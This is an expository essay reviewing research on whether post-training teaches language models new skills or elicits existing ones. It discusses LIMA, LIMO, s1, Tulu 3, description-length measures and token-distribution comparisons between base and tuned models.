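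The two categories also overlap. For the multi-step questions, GPT-4o had to mark an answer as a format error if it jumped straight to the conclusion, but skipping the steps could equally count as a failure of reasoning.

The simplest version of the argument still holds despite these objections. Format errors in mathematics had levelled off by 100 examples, but the score on the fitted curve then rose from about 36% to 62%, so better formatting can't explain most of the gain.

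### New skill, or the same skill used more reliably

The remaining question is whether the model gained a skill or became more consistent at using one it had. A model that solves each of 100 problems on four attempts out of ten will score about 40% when tested once on each. If fine-tuning raises that to six attempts out of ten, it will score about 60%, even though it could already solve every problem some of the time. Another model might solve 40 of the problems every time and the other 60 never, then learn to solve 20 of those 60. Its score would also rise from 40% to 60%, so the increase alone doesn't show which kind of change took place.

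One way to check whether fine-tuning added an ability or the base model already had it is to take many answers from the base model on each problem and count the problems it never solves. Another is to put a few worked solutions in the base model's prompt, which doesn't change its weights and so can't add a skill to them. Raghavendra and colleagues tested every model without worked examples in the prompt, so the base model had to guess what kind of answer was wanted, and its score is a poor measure of what it could do.

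They seem to recognise the ambiguity, writing that during post-training models can improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". A supporter of the hypothesis could accept the second possibility. Vergara-Browne and colleagues later reinterpreted the same kind of result in terms of the length of the program needed to reach a given score, which makes the distinction between new and old skills less sharp.

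The experiment is most damaging to the small-data claim, at least as Raghavendra and colleagues state it. They describe the claim as saying that a small number of examples can "saturate" performance on a task, so that more examples bring no further gain. This is false for mathematics on these models. Zhou and colleagues made a softer claim, that a small set is enough to tune a model to produce good replies. They never said that a thousand examples would bring out everything a model could do in mathematics. Still, *LIMA* would have misled developers who took it as advice on how much data to collect for any product that has to do mathematics correctly. Raghavendra and colleagues also test whether fine-tuning can add recent news to a model, which bears on the knowledge claim.

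### The reply from 800 examples

Four months after Scale AI published its study, two groups reported that about a thousand examples were enough for large gains on much harder mathematics. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, and tested on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 800 problems with long worked solutions, and its AIME score rose from 16.5% to 63.3%. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 1,000 examples, most of them mathematical, and its score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. That training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The starting scores differ perhaps because Ye and colleagues averaged four attempts at each problem and Muennighoff and colleagues took one. The exam has 30 problems, so one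 more correct answer raises a single-attempt score by 3.3 percentage points.

Both teams also varied the amount of data. MATH500, in the last column, is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's.

| Study | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | None | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | 400 selected | 57.5% | 94.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | 800 selected | 63.3% | 95.6% |
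| Ye and colleagues | 2,000 selected | 69.6% | 95.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 selected | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 59,000, including the selected 1,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |

These results look much more like the jump and plateau that the hypothesis predicts. The first 400 examples added 41 points on AIME, and the next 1,600 added 12. When Muennighoff and colleagues used 59 times as much data, their model solved only one more problem, and the margin of error on that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. Training on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions, which are much more concise, left the model at 6.5%, worse than before training. Ye and colleagues use that score in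 their abstract as the figure for earlier fine-tuned models, which makes their own gain look bigger than the comparison with the untuned model does.

How the teams chose their examples also suggests that the model was learning a way of working. Ye and colleagues collected solutions from three existing reasoning models and ranked them by a simple formula. Length counted for 30% of the score. The rest depended on how often the solution used words that express checking (like "verify"), doubt (like "perhaps") or logical connection (like "therefore"). To test the formula, they took 500 problems for which they had several correct solutions and trained separate models on high-ranked and low-ranked solutions. The models trained on higher-ranked solutions did better, though the problems were the same and every answer was correct.

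Muennighoff and colleagues went further and kept wrong answers in their training data, because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. They took their 1,000 solutions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and their automatic marker judged only 53.6% correct. A model seems unlikely to learn mathematics from a set in which nearly half the solutions are wrong, but it could easily learn to write at length, try several approaches and check its work.

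They also improved the tuned model's performance without more training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their program blocked the stop signal and inserted the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the insertion it rechecked the letters and found the third. Doing this repeatedly raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, though beyond a certain point the model only repeated itself. The word "Wait" doesn't supply the mathematics needed to solve two more competition problems, so the model must already have had it.

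Muennighoff and colleagues guess that the model was exposed to large amounts of reasoning in pretraining and that the 1,000 examples "activate" it. They compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI*, which retells the s1 work in 2026, makes the stronger claim that the result reveals reasoning latent in the pretrained weights.

A model did score higher with more data from a stronger source. Muennighoff and colleagues list a score of 72.6% for a model of the same size that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples. They leave open whether 1,000 examples could match that. A third model, trained on 17,000 examples from DeepSeek's R1, scored 63.3%, the same as Ye and colleagues got from 800 examples. The solutions came from different models in each case, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to quantity.

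### What the starting model had already learned

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is an odd choice for testing the superficial alignment hypothesis because it is not a base model. Alibaba had already given it the kind of training whose importance is in dispute. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes SFT on more than a million examples, including step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and 70,000 new logic questions. Two stages of reinforcement learning followed, the first aimed partly at reasoning. Ye and colleagues trained the model on their 800 examples after all of this. Raghavendra and colleagues had excluded such models because of their earlier training.

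The model's pretraining data also included a lot of mathematics. Qwen Team used 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for the previous version, and included data it had collected for a specialised mathematics model. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) puts that specialised collection at over a trillion tokens, though it isn't clear how much went into the general model. Much of the new material was machine-written. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes using an earlier Qwen model extensively to generate mathematical data, and Qwen Team had two of its existing assistants write data for the general model's pretraining. Such text may closely resemble SFT data, so it is hard to separate pretraining from tuning here too.

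To test how much the starting model mattered, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture, on the same 800 examples. It scored 9.2% on AIME, against 63.3% for the newer model, and about 65% on MATH500, against 95.6%. Size also mattered a lot. After the same training, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights scored 2.5% on AIME, and one with 72 billion scored 68.3%.

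So 800 examples can't make every model good at competition mathematics. Ye and colleagues propose that a few examples are enough only when the model already has comprehensive knowledge of the subject, and they credit the gap between the two Qwen models to better pretraining. But both models had already been post-trained as assistants, and Alibaba had also expanded the newer one's mathematical post-training. The comparison therefore shows that the ability existed before training on the 800 examples, but not which earlier stage produced it. If it came from the million SFT examples, the result counts against the capability claim. A cleaner test would start from the Qwen2.5 base model.

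Leaked test questions could also explain the gain. Both teams removed overlaps between their own training sets and the tests, but they could not do the same for Alibaba's pretraining data. The 2024 exam took place about ten months before Qwen Team published its report, so that data could have included discussions of the problems. The 2025 exam took place too late for that. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page, reports that a version tuned on 817 examples scored 44.6% on the 2025 exam. That is well above the untuned model's score on the 2024 exam, so leakage is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

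These experiments conflict with Scale AI's less than they first appear to, because they started from different kinds of models. Raghavendra and colleagues started from base models and found that thousands of examples kept improving their scores on school arithmetic. The models in the later studies had already been trained on many more examples than that. They did not yet reason at length, and a few hundred demonstrations taught them to. Ye and colleagues found that this carried over to other subjects. Training on mathematics alone raised their model's score on GPQA, a set of postgraduate science questions, from 48.0% to 70.7%.

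### What developers do in practice

Developers who publish their methods use more than a thousand examples. One of the most detailed open recipes, *Tulu 3* (2024), starts from Llama 3 base models and uses 939,344 prompts for SFT alone. Just over half are mathematical (about 334,000) or concern coding (142,000). General conversation, which is most of what LIMA's examples taught, makes up around an eighth. Its developers built specialised mathematics models to find out how high a score was possible, then adjusted the mixture to bring the general model's score closer to that level. They followed SFT with a preference stage, which used roughly 350,000 comparisons between replies, and then with RLVR.

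Newer recipes, such as *K2-Horizon*'s, can be even larger. Datasets get this large partly because an assistant has to handle code, safety and dozens of languages, and each needs its own examples. A large total therefore isn't evidence that any one skill needs that much data.

The scores in *Tulu 3* also give a rough check on Scale AI's law. Extending the law's mathematics curve for Llama 3 8B to 334,000 training examples gives a score of 102%. The 8-billion-weight Tülu model scored 76.2% on GSM8K after SFT, even with eight worked examples in its prompt. The training examples and test conditions differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the curve must flatten well before 334,000 examples.

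The later stages kept raising the mathematics scores. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the same model scored 31.5% after SFT, 42.0% after the preference stage and 43.7% after RLVR. The preference stage added about ten points even though it trained the model on comparisons between better and worse replies, some of which the model had written itself. That looks more like learning to choose among things it could already do than learning new mathematics, although other models had written some of the replies.

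Its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, barely changed. It was 29.3% after both SFT and the preference stage, and 29.1% at the end. Over the same stages, the 70-billion-weight model gained nine points on MATH and lost two on PopQA. Hundreds of thousands of further training prompts after SFT made these models considerably better at mathematics but added no measurable factual knowledge, which is a reason to judge the claims about capability and knowledge separately.

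## The case that post-training makes existing ability cheap to reach

A test score can rise because a model has learned a new skill or because it uses an old one more reliably. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information someone has to add to a model before it reaches a given score. If a few hundred bytes are enough, the model must already have contained nearly everything the task needs, because a course in arithmetic wouldn't fit in so little space. If it takes gigabytes, the skill may have come from the addition. They conclude that a pretrained model can reach high scores, but often only with a lot of added information, and that after post-training it needs little to reach the same scores.

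### Measuring a task by its shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task T by four things, written (X, Y, p, S). For school arithmetic, X is the set of texts that can go in and Y the set of texts that can come out. The distribution p gives the probability of meeting each problem, so the question about Natalia's clips has some probability and a soup recipe has none. The scoring function S returns 1 for a correct answer (72, for the clips) and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average result on problems drawn from p:

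score_T(P) = E[S(x, P(x))], with x drawn from p

A program that solves nine problems in ten scores 90%. The task complexity at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

The program can use only what its own code contains. To score 90% on word problems, it would have to read English, plan the steps and do the sums, so C(T_90%) is presumably very large. A low target needs much less code, because a program that always prints "10" is only a few characters long and will occasionally be right.

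The next step is to give the program a model's weights, θ, without counting their length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

A few lines of code that load the model and pass it the problem may now be enough. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that score.

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if it needs at most b bits to reach a score of δ on it, or C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b. For example, a model that needs 5,000 bits to reach 70% on word problems is (5,000, 70%)-adaptable to them. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own, but a pretrained model is adaptable to them with a small b and a high δ. This version does not use the words "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format", which caused much of the earlier argument.

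Task complexity is based on Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from the 1960s that defines the information in a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million ones in a row contain little information because a short loop prints them, while a million coin tosses contain a lot because a program can rarely do much better than list them. Task complexity extends this measure from one exact string to an endless supply of problems, and allows for imperfect scores. No algorithm can compute either measure. People can find a short program, but in general they can't prove that no shorter one exists.

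### Prompts, training examples and stored weights

If a 5,000-bit program scores 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore looked for short programs that score well, and counted the bits in each Python script and any data it loads. They built the programs in three ways.

The simplest programs store a prompt, such as a few worked problems, and put it in front of each new problem. Others store training examples, fine-tune the model on them when they run, and answer with the tuned model. The longest programs store the result of fine-tuning, either as a complete set of new weights or as an adapter, a much smaller set of weights added to the original ones. Most stored weights count as 16 bits each.

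Arithmetic coding uses the model's predictions to compress the prompts and training examples. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose the working for Natalia's problem continues with the tokens "24" and "clips". If the model assigns "24" a probability of 1/2, that token takes one bit. If it then assigns "clips" a probability of 1/4, that adds two more. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, keeps the half that belongs to "24", and then keeps the quarter of that half that belongs to "clips". The remaining interval is 1/8 wide, and three binary digits are enough to identify it. A program with access to the same model can reverse the steps and recover both tokens.

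Text that the model already predicts well therefore takes up very little space. The programs that store training examples save more space by compressing one batch, training the model on it, and using the slightly improved model to compress the next. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure as a message between two people. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it, but sending him the weights might take billions of bits. Bob already has the original model, the problems and the training recipe, so Alice sends him only the compressed answers, and he repeats the training to get identical weights.

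### A score of 72% from 545 bytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. With an empty prompt, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or roughly 90 words of plain English) raised the larger Olmo 3's score to 72.2%.

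The part of the program that deals with arithmetic is probably even shorter. The script for a prompt program takes up 3,704 bits, so if the winning program was of this kind, as most of the shortest ones were, the compressed prompt needed only about 650 bits. The program is also too short to contain an answer key, since a thousand numerical answers at ten bits each would take 10,000 bits. The ability to solve these problems must have been in the pretrained weights, so Scale AI's scores for untuned models, which had no worked examples to follow, probably understated what those models could do.

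Short programs worked for translation too. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference version. But the models needed a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on IFEval, a software-checked test of whether replies obey rules such as avoiding commas. If alignment mainly teaches format, one might expect this test to need the shortest programs. The comparison is rough because the tests had different training sets and different best scores, but it doesn't suggest that format is always easy to teach.

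Studies that count trained weights also support this view. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the improvement from training all of them, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. At 16 bits each, 10,000 weights take up only 20 kilobytes.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers (26 bytes), with fixed random matrices spreading their effect across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the model before this training, taken from another group's tests. The harder tests are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks,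 training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

Twenty-six bytes can't contain new mathematics, so two-thirds of that improvement must have come from ability already in the model. But this model is another Qwen2.5 assistant, so the ability could have come from its earlier post-training. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. With so few numbers to train, SFT reached only 83% on GSM8K, less than reinforcement learning. They attribute this to SFT making the model fit every token of a sample solution, including incidental wording, whereas a reward depends only on whether an attempt succeeded.

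### A good score and a better one

The same framework offers a way to reconcile the hypothesis with the steadily rising scores that Raghavendra and colleagues counted against it. A model may need very little information to reach a good score but a great deal to reach a slightly better one, which is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the target score δ part of their definition.

For the largest Olmo 3, for example, they needed a program of 545 bytes to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. Reaching 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long, at 151 kilobytes, the size of a typical image file. Their longest programs did little better than that, and they suggest that going further might take considerably more information.

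This is a fair answer to the claim that a rising curve disproves the hypothesis. But it also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a supporter can accept any curve that reaches a respectable score early, however long it keeps rising afterward.

### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured the smaller models at different points in their training. The best program they found for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 scored 1.1% on GSM8K with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. The table gives the program length at which the pretrained models stopped improving.

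| Pretrained model | Test | Best score | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |

The post-trained versions gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues emphasise the change in program length and conclude that post-training "collapses" the complexity of strong performance.

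The 6.2-gigabyte figure probably overstates this collapse. SmolLM3's 3 billion weights take up roughly that much space at 16 bits each, so the program evidently contains a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. A program that long could instead contain the post-trained SmolLM3 and score 82.8% without using the pretrained weights.

The program is also much longer than necessary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the GSM8K dataset at 30 million bits, under 4 megabytes. A program that stored the data and the training settings could in principle rebuild the same weights, as Bob does. They use this argument against BitDelta, a 2024 method that compresses a fine-tuning update to about one bit per weight, because the training data are even smaller. The argument is stronger at 16 bits per weight.

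Other evidence suggests that 16 bits per weight is a high estimate. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a lower bound of 2.00 bits per weight for LoRA adapters, the most common kind. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that zip compression shrank the models by a fifth, but did not use it because it slowed the experiments.

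The results for Olmo 3 are a better guide. Its programs shrank from 625 kilobytes or 3.1 megabytes to about one kilobyte, a factor of roughly 500 to 2,500. That is still a large reduction, but post-training may not have caused all of it.

Both models' post-training data included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval. A program for the pretrained model has to include such examples, whereas the post-trained model has already learned from them. The post-trained model's program is therefore shorter partly because post-training added information to the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this problem and repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but the program lengths they quote for the collapse come from GSM8K and IFEval.

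The comparison also appears to mix the effects of mid-training with those of post-training, because the "pretrained" checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage. After that stage, SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training, which used 37.5 billion unique tokens. Olmo 3 trained on another 150 billion, including the worked reasoning and instructions described earlier. Testing the checkpoint after mid-training would show how much of the change came before post-training.

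### Lambert's Formula 1 team

Lambert had already reached a similar view of post-training without measuring bits. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects, describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". He compares the base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team starts the year with. The team spends the season improving the aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more that way than from one chassis to the next. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A new round of post-training raised its average test score from 35 to 48 while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

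Lambert nevertheless thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong. He says Zhou and colleagues had some important intuitions but drew the wrong lesson about data. A few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour a lot and raise its scores on tests of chat quality, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He says this is why Meta wouldn't train its Llama chat models on the LIMA set alone.

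He also objects to the word "superficial". Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on a wide range of reasoning tests. He argues that a change with such large effects is not superficial, even if every ingredient of that behaviour was present after pretraining. People who say that post-training is "just for vibes" make the same mistake, because a model's style can affect how well it works.

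Although Vergara-Browne and colleagues group Lambert with the critics, the two sides agree about much of what happens in post-training. They disagree about whether to call a change superficial because it takes little information or substantial because it has large effects.

Lambert also considers the objection that developers teach skills with enormous datasets, such as OpenMathInstruct 2, whose developers reported improvements with up to 14.3 million examples. He replies that most of the gain came early in training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can improve a model well beyond what millions of worked solutions achieved. He takes this as the strongest evidence for elicitation. However, the model makes many attempts at each problem and gets a reward for every attempt, so the number of problems is an underestimate of how much feedback it receives.

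He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and "often safer to assume" that the model saw it in pretraining. That may be sensible advice for a developer, but it is a weaker argument for elicitation because it counts every uncertain case in favour of the theory. His definition of post-training also includes mid-training, much of which looks more like teaching than elicitation.

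Lambert has since narrowed his claim. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, he writes that the elicitation theory will probably hold only for lighter post-training, such as specialising a model for one use, because the computation used in post-training has grown. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By 2026, a single experiment on reinforcement learning methods could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

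### Bits are not the only cost

Post-training that uses more computation doesn't necessarily add more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Finding some of the programs that store weights meant fine-tuning a whole model on 395,000 mathematics examples. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained fit into 26 bytes, but finding them took three passes through the training problems with four attempts at each. A laboratory could spend millions of GPU-hours searching for a very short program, so an ability that takes little space to store and transmit could still take a lot of computation to reach.

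The count also leaves out software libraries. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat Python and all its libraries as part of the machine, so the large body of code that loads and runs a language model adds nothing to the count. They admit that someone could abuse this rule by hiding an entire solution in a library, and say they didn't. In theory, changing the programming language or the set of free libraries can alter a task's complexity by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the task. But that amount could be much larger than 4,358 bits, so the number is useful for comparing programs under the same rules, not as an absolute measure of a skill's size. The scripts alone vary between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, enough to affect the order of the shortest programs.

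In a summary for general readers, Vergara-Browne and colleagues say their result supports the intuition that post-training "does not add much new information". Their experiments don't quite show this, because they estimate the least information a model needs to reach a given score on one task. Real post-training covers many tasks at once and may add far more than the minimum for each. For example, a short prompt that gets a model to 72% on word problems doesn't measure how much a model learned from billions of tokens of post-training.

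### What would count against the hypothesis

Under the restated hypothesis, useful tasks are complex without a model and simple with one, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the complexity with a model. They can't calculate C(T_δ) for word problems, because that would mean finding the shortest program that solves them from scratch. When they used random weights, which contain no knowledge of arithmetic, the best program scored only 1.1% even with training. This hints that the problems are hard to solve from scratch, but it shows only that their methods fail without pretraining, and a different kind of program might succeed. It is still an assumption that word problems are hard to solve from scratch, though few people would doubt it, so nobody has measured how much information pretraining supplied.

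Their estimates can also support the hypothesis much more easily than refute it. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is low, but failing to find one might only mean that the search wasn't good enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried combining stored examples with a few trained weights and got no improvement, but they couldn't tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the new method was poor.

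They also don't specify how small b must be or how high δ must be, because they consider any single threshold arbitrary. Instead, they publish the whole curve of lengths and scores. This is reasonable as measurement, but the hypothesis claims only that "many" tasks have "relatively" short programs for "relatively" high scores, so even ten tasks without such programs wouldn't refute it.

A version of the hypothesis with fixed thresholds could be shown to be false. For example, it might claim that a pretrained model can reach nine-tenths of its post-trained score with a program of under a megabyte. SmolLM3 would then have to reach about 75% on GSM8K, but none of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for the pretrained checkpoint scored above 58.4%. On present evidence this version is false for that model, although a better program might reach the threshold, and mid-training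 might explain the gap. The new hypothesis leaves its quantities vague, but it still improves on the vague terms of the original because people who disagree can choose their thresholds and look at the same curve.

Donoway and colleagues propose a measure meant to separate elicitation from teaching. They are partly concerned with safety, because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that a model already has, whereas teaching a model that ability would take more information. A model's ordinary score may not distinguish the two cases.

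Their measure, excess description length, compares how many bits it takes to encode answers during and after training. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 word problems, and just before it learns each answer, someone records how many bits it takes to encode that answer using the model's current predictions. The total is 3,000 bits. After training, answers to new problems take an average of 2 bits each, or 2,000 bits for a thousand. The excess description length is the difference, 1,000 bits, which is the information from the training set that helps with new problems. If the answers were random, the difference would be around zero, because nothing the model memorised would help it later.

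One example can be enough when the model only needs to know what kind of answer to give. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and a single sample answer can show which kind the user wants. When examples have to teach the model a task that depends on many separate ideas, it can't do well until it has seen most of them, so each new example may add more useful information than the last until nearly all the ideas are covered.

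*Bits That Count* reports both patterns in real models, on tasks that include arithmetic and science questions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and controlled experiments linked the patterns to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. The capability claim can therefore be tested by training a base model on a chosen skill. If the result looks like teaching, the claim fails for that skill.

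The measure depends on the training method, so changing the settings can alter the result. A model can also make rapid early progress by learning the format of an answer rather than the skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself. This works for word problems, which end in a number, but is harder to apply to tasks such as proofs, where the skill is in the steps.

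## Which words change between a base model and its tuned version

If tuning changes only a model's style, a tuned model and its base model should differ in their use of words like "Hello" and "However" but choose the same names, dates and numbers. Researchers can check this by comparing the models' token distributions, which are the probabilities each model assigns to the possible next tokens, at each position in a text. This comparison doesn't use raters, so it avoids the problem of raters rewarding a confident tone.

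Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared three tuned models with their base models and found that 5% to 7% of tokens changed substantially, mostly greetings, connecting words and disclaimers. They called this direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which the *LIMA* experiment had supported only indirectly.

### Ranking the tuned model's words

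Lin and colleagues' web page for the project, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), gives the method in four steps:

1. Choose a base model and a tuned version of it.
2. Give the tuned model a question and let it write an answer, always taking its most probable token.
3. At each position in that answer, give the base model the question and everything the tuned model has written so far, and record the base model's distribution for the next token.
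4. Find where the tuned model's token comes in the base model's ranking.

A position is unshifted if the tuned model's token ranks first in the base model's predictions, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

Suppose a user asks which dog breed is smallest, and the tuned model replies, "Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the Chihuahua." This example follows one in the paper, but the ranks below are invented. Each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

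| What the base model has in front of it | Tuned model's next token | Base model's rank for it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Thank | 40th | Shifted |
| … Thank | you | 1st | Unshifted |
| … Thank you for | asking | 3rd | Marginal |
| … Thank you for asking | ! | 2nd | Marginal |
| … The smallest | breed | 1st | Unshifted |
| … The smallest breed is the | Chihuahua | 1st | Unshifted |

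If the other six tokens all rank first, 9 of the 12 positions are unshifted, and at 11 of them the token is among the base model's top three. The base model would not have opened with thanks, but given the start of the reply, it predicted the right dog.

Lin and colleagues compared base and tuned models on 1,000 prompts, of which 800 were ordinary requests and 200 were harmful or hostile. They tested Llama 2 7B against Meta's chat version, which had been through RLHF. Of the chat version's tokens, 77.7% were the base model's top choice ("unshifted") and 92.2% were in its top three. Two models tuned only by SFT, Vicuna (also built on Llama 2) and Mistral-Instruct, gave similar results. The paper puts the share of "shifted" tokens, those outside the top three, at 5% to 7% in one place and 5% to 8% in another. The second range fits the 92.2% figure better.

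The tokens that shifted most often were similar for all three pairs. Some open a reply politely, such as "Hello", "Thank" and the "Of" in "Of course". Others organise the reply, such as "Here", which often introduces a list, or the number that begins one. A third group expresses caution or refusal, including "However", "cannot", "sorry" and the first piece of "Remember", which tends to introduce a closing reminder. Words that stated the facts of an answer, such as the dog's name and weight, were mostly at unshifted positions.

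Shifts also became rarer as the answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked, on average, among the base model's top five tokens. By the end of long answers, the base model gave that choice a probability close to 1.

This is good evidence for the knowledge claim. If tuning had taught the model a fact that the base model lacked, such as the name of a newly elected mayor, the base model would probably rank that name far down its list, and the position would count as shifted. The two models also share the same pretraining, unlike those in the comparison between LIMA and GPT-4. But Lin and colleagues also conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, and a count of tokens is not enough to support that.

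### What a count of tokens leaves out

At every position, the base model continues text that the tuned model wrote, so it never builds on its own earlier choices. In the example, the base model's first choice after the question might have been another question about dogs, and it might then never have reached the Chihuahua. The method measures how well a base model can predict each token of a good answer from the tokens before it, rather than whether it can produce such an answer by itself.

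If each token had a 77.7% chance of matching the base model's first choice, independently of the others, ten tokens in a row would match only about 8% of the time (0.777 to the power of 10), and fifty in a row about three times in a million. Long runs of agreement are more common than this in real replies, because shifts cluster at the start. Even so, the chat version of Llama 2 7B wrote replies of 247 words on average. If 22.3% of the tokens in a reply of that length differed from the base model's first choice, there would be more than 50 differences.

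The calculation shows only that two models can have a high rate of agreement per token and still write completely different answers. It doesn't show that the base model's own answer would be worse, because a different word choice is often harmless, such as "large" instead of "big".

Some of the agreement is also not specific to these two models. Almost any language model would rank "you" first after "Thank", and the remaining pieces of a long word are easy to predict from the first. An unrelated base model might match a large share of the same tokens. Running one on the same answers would show how much of the 77.7% comes from the ordinary predictability of English. The top-three figure is an even looser measure of agreement, since a token can rank third with a probability of 2%.

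Shifts may decline because tuning mostly affects openings, or because by the fiftieth token the base model has 49 tokens of a well-organised reply to imitate, which partly substitute for tuning. Lin and colleagues accept the second explanation and treat it as support for their view. They point out that the base model could answer fluently from the opening "Thank you for asking! The", and this led them to try replacing tuning with a prompt.

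The hardest inference to defend is that tuning changes only style because most shifted tokens look stylistic. "Cannot" is a common word with no factual content, but if it comes third in a reply to someone asking for help with a crime, it determines whether that person gets help. "However" can reverse the conclusion of the sentence before it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) note in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that safety behaviour depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. A count that gives every position the same weight doesn't distinguish polite phrasing from words that determine whether the model helps.

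To find out what the shifted tokens do, someone has to change them and see what happens to the answer.

### Swapping tokens between two models

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment on Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with RLVR, SimpleRL and DAPO. Qwen2.5-32B is a base model, unlike the Instruct version used in the *LIMO* and *s1* experiments. SimpleRL's training keeps the model closer to its starting point, while DAPO's allows larger changes and produces higher scores.

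Ranks ignore how confident a model is, so Meng and colleagues compared whole distributions using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the base model's distribution at some position, Q the distribution of the model trained with RLVR, and M the average of the two:

M = ½(P + Q)

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log(P(v)/M(v)). It measures how poorly M predicts tokens drawn from P. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the two models' distributions are identical and about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when they have no tokens in common.

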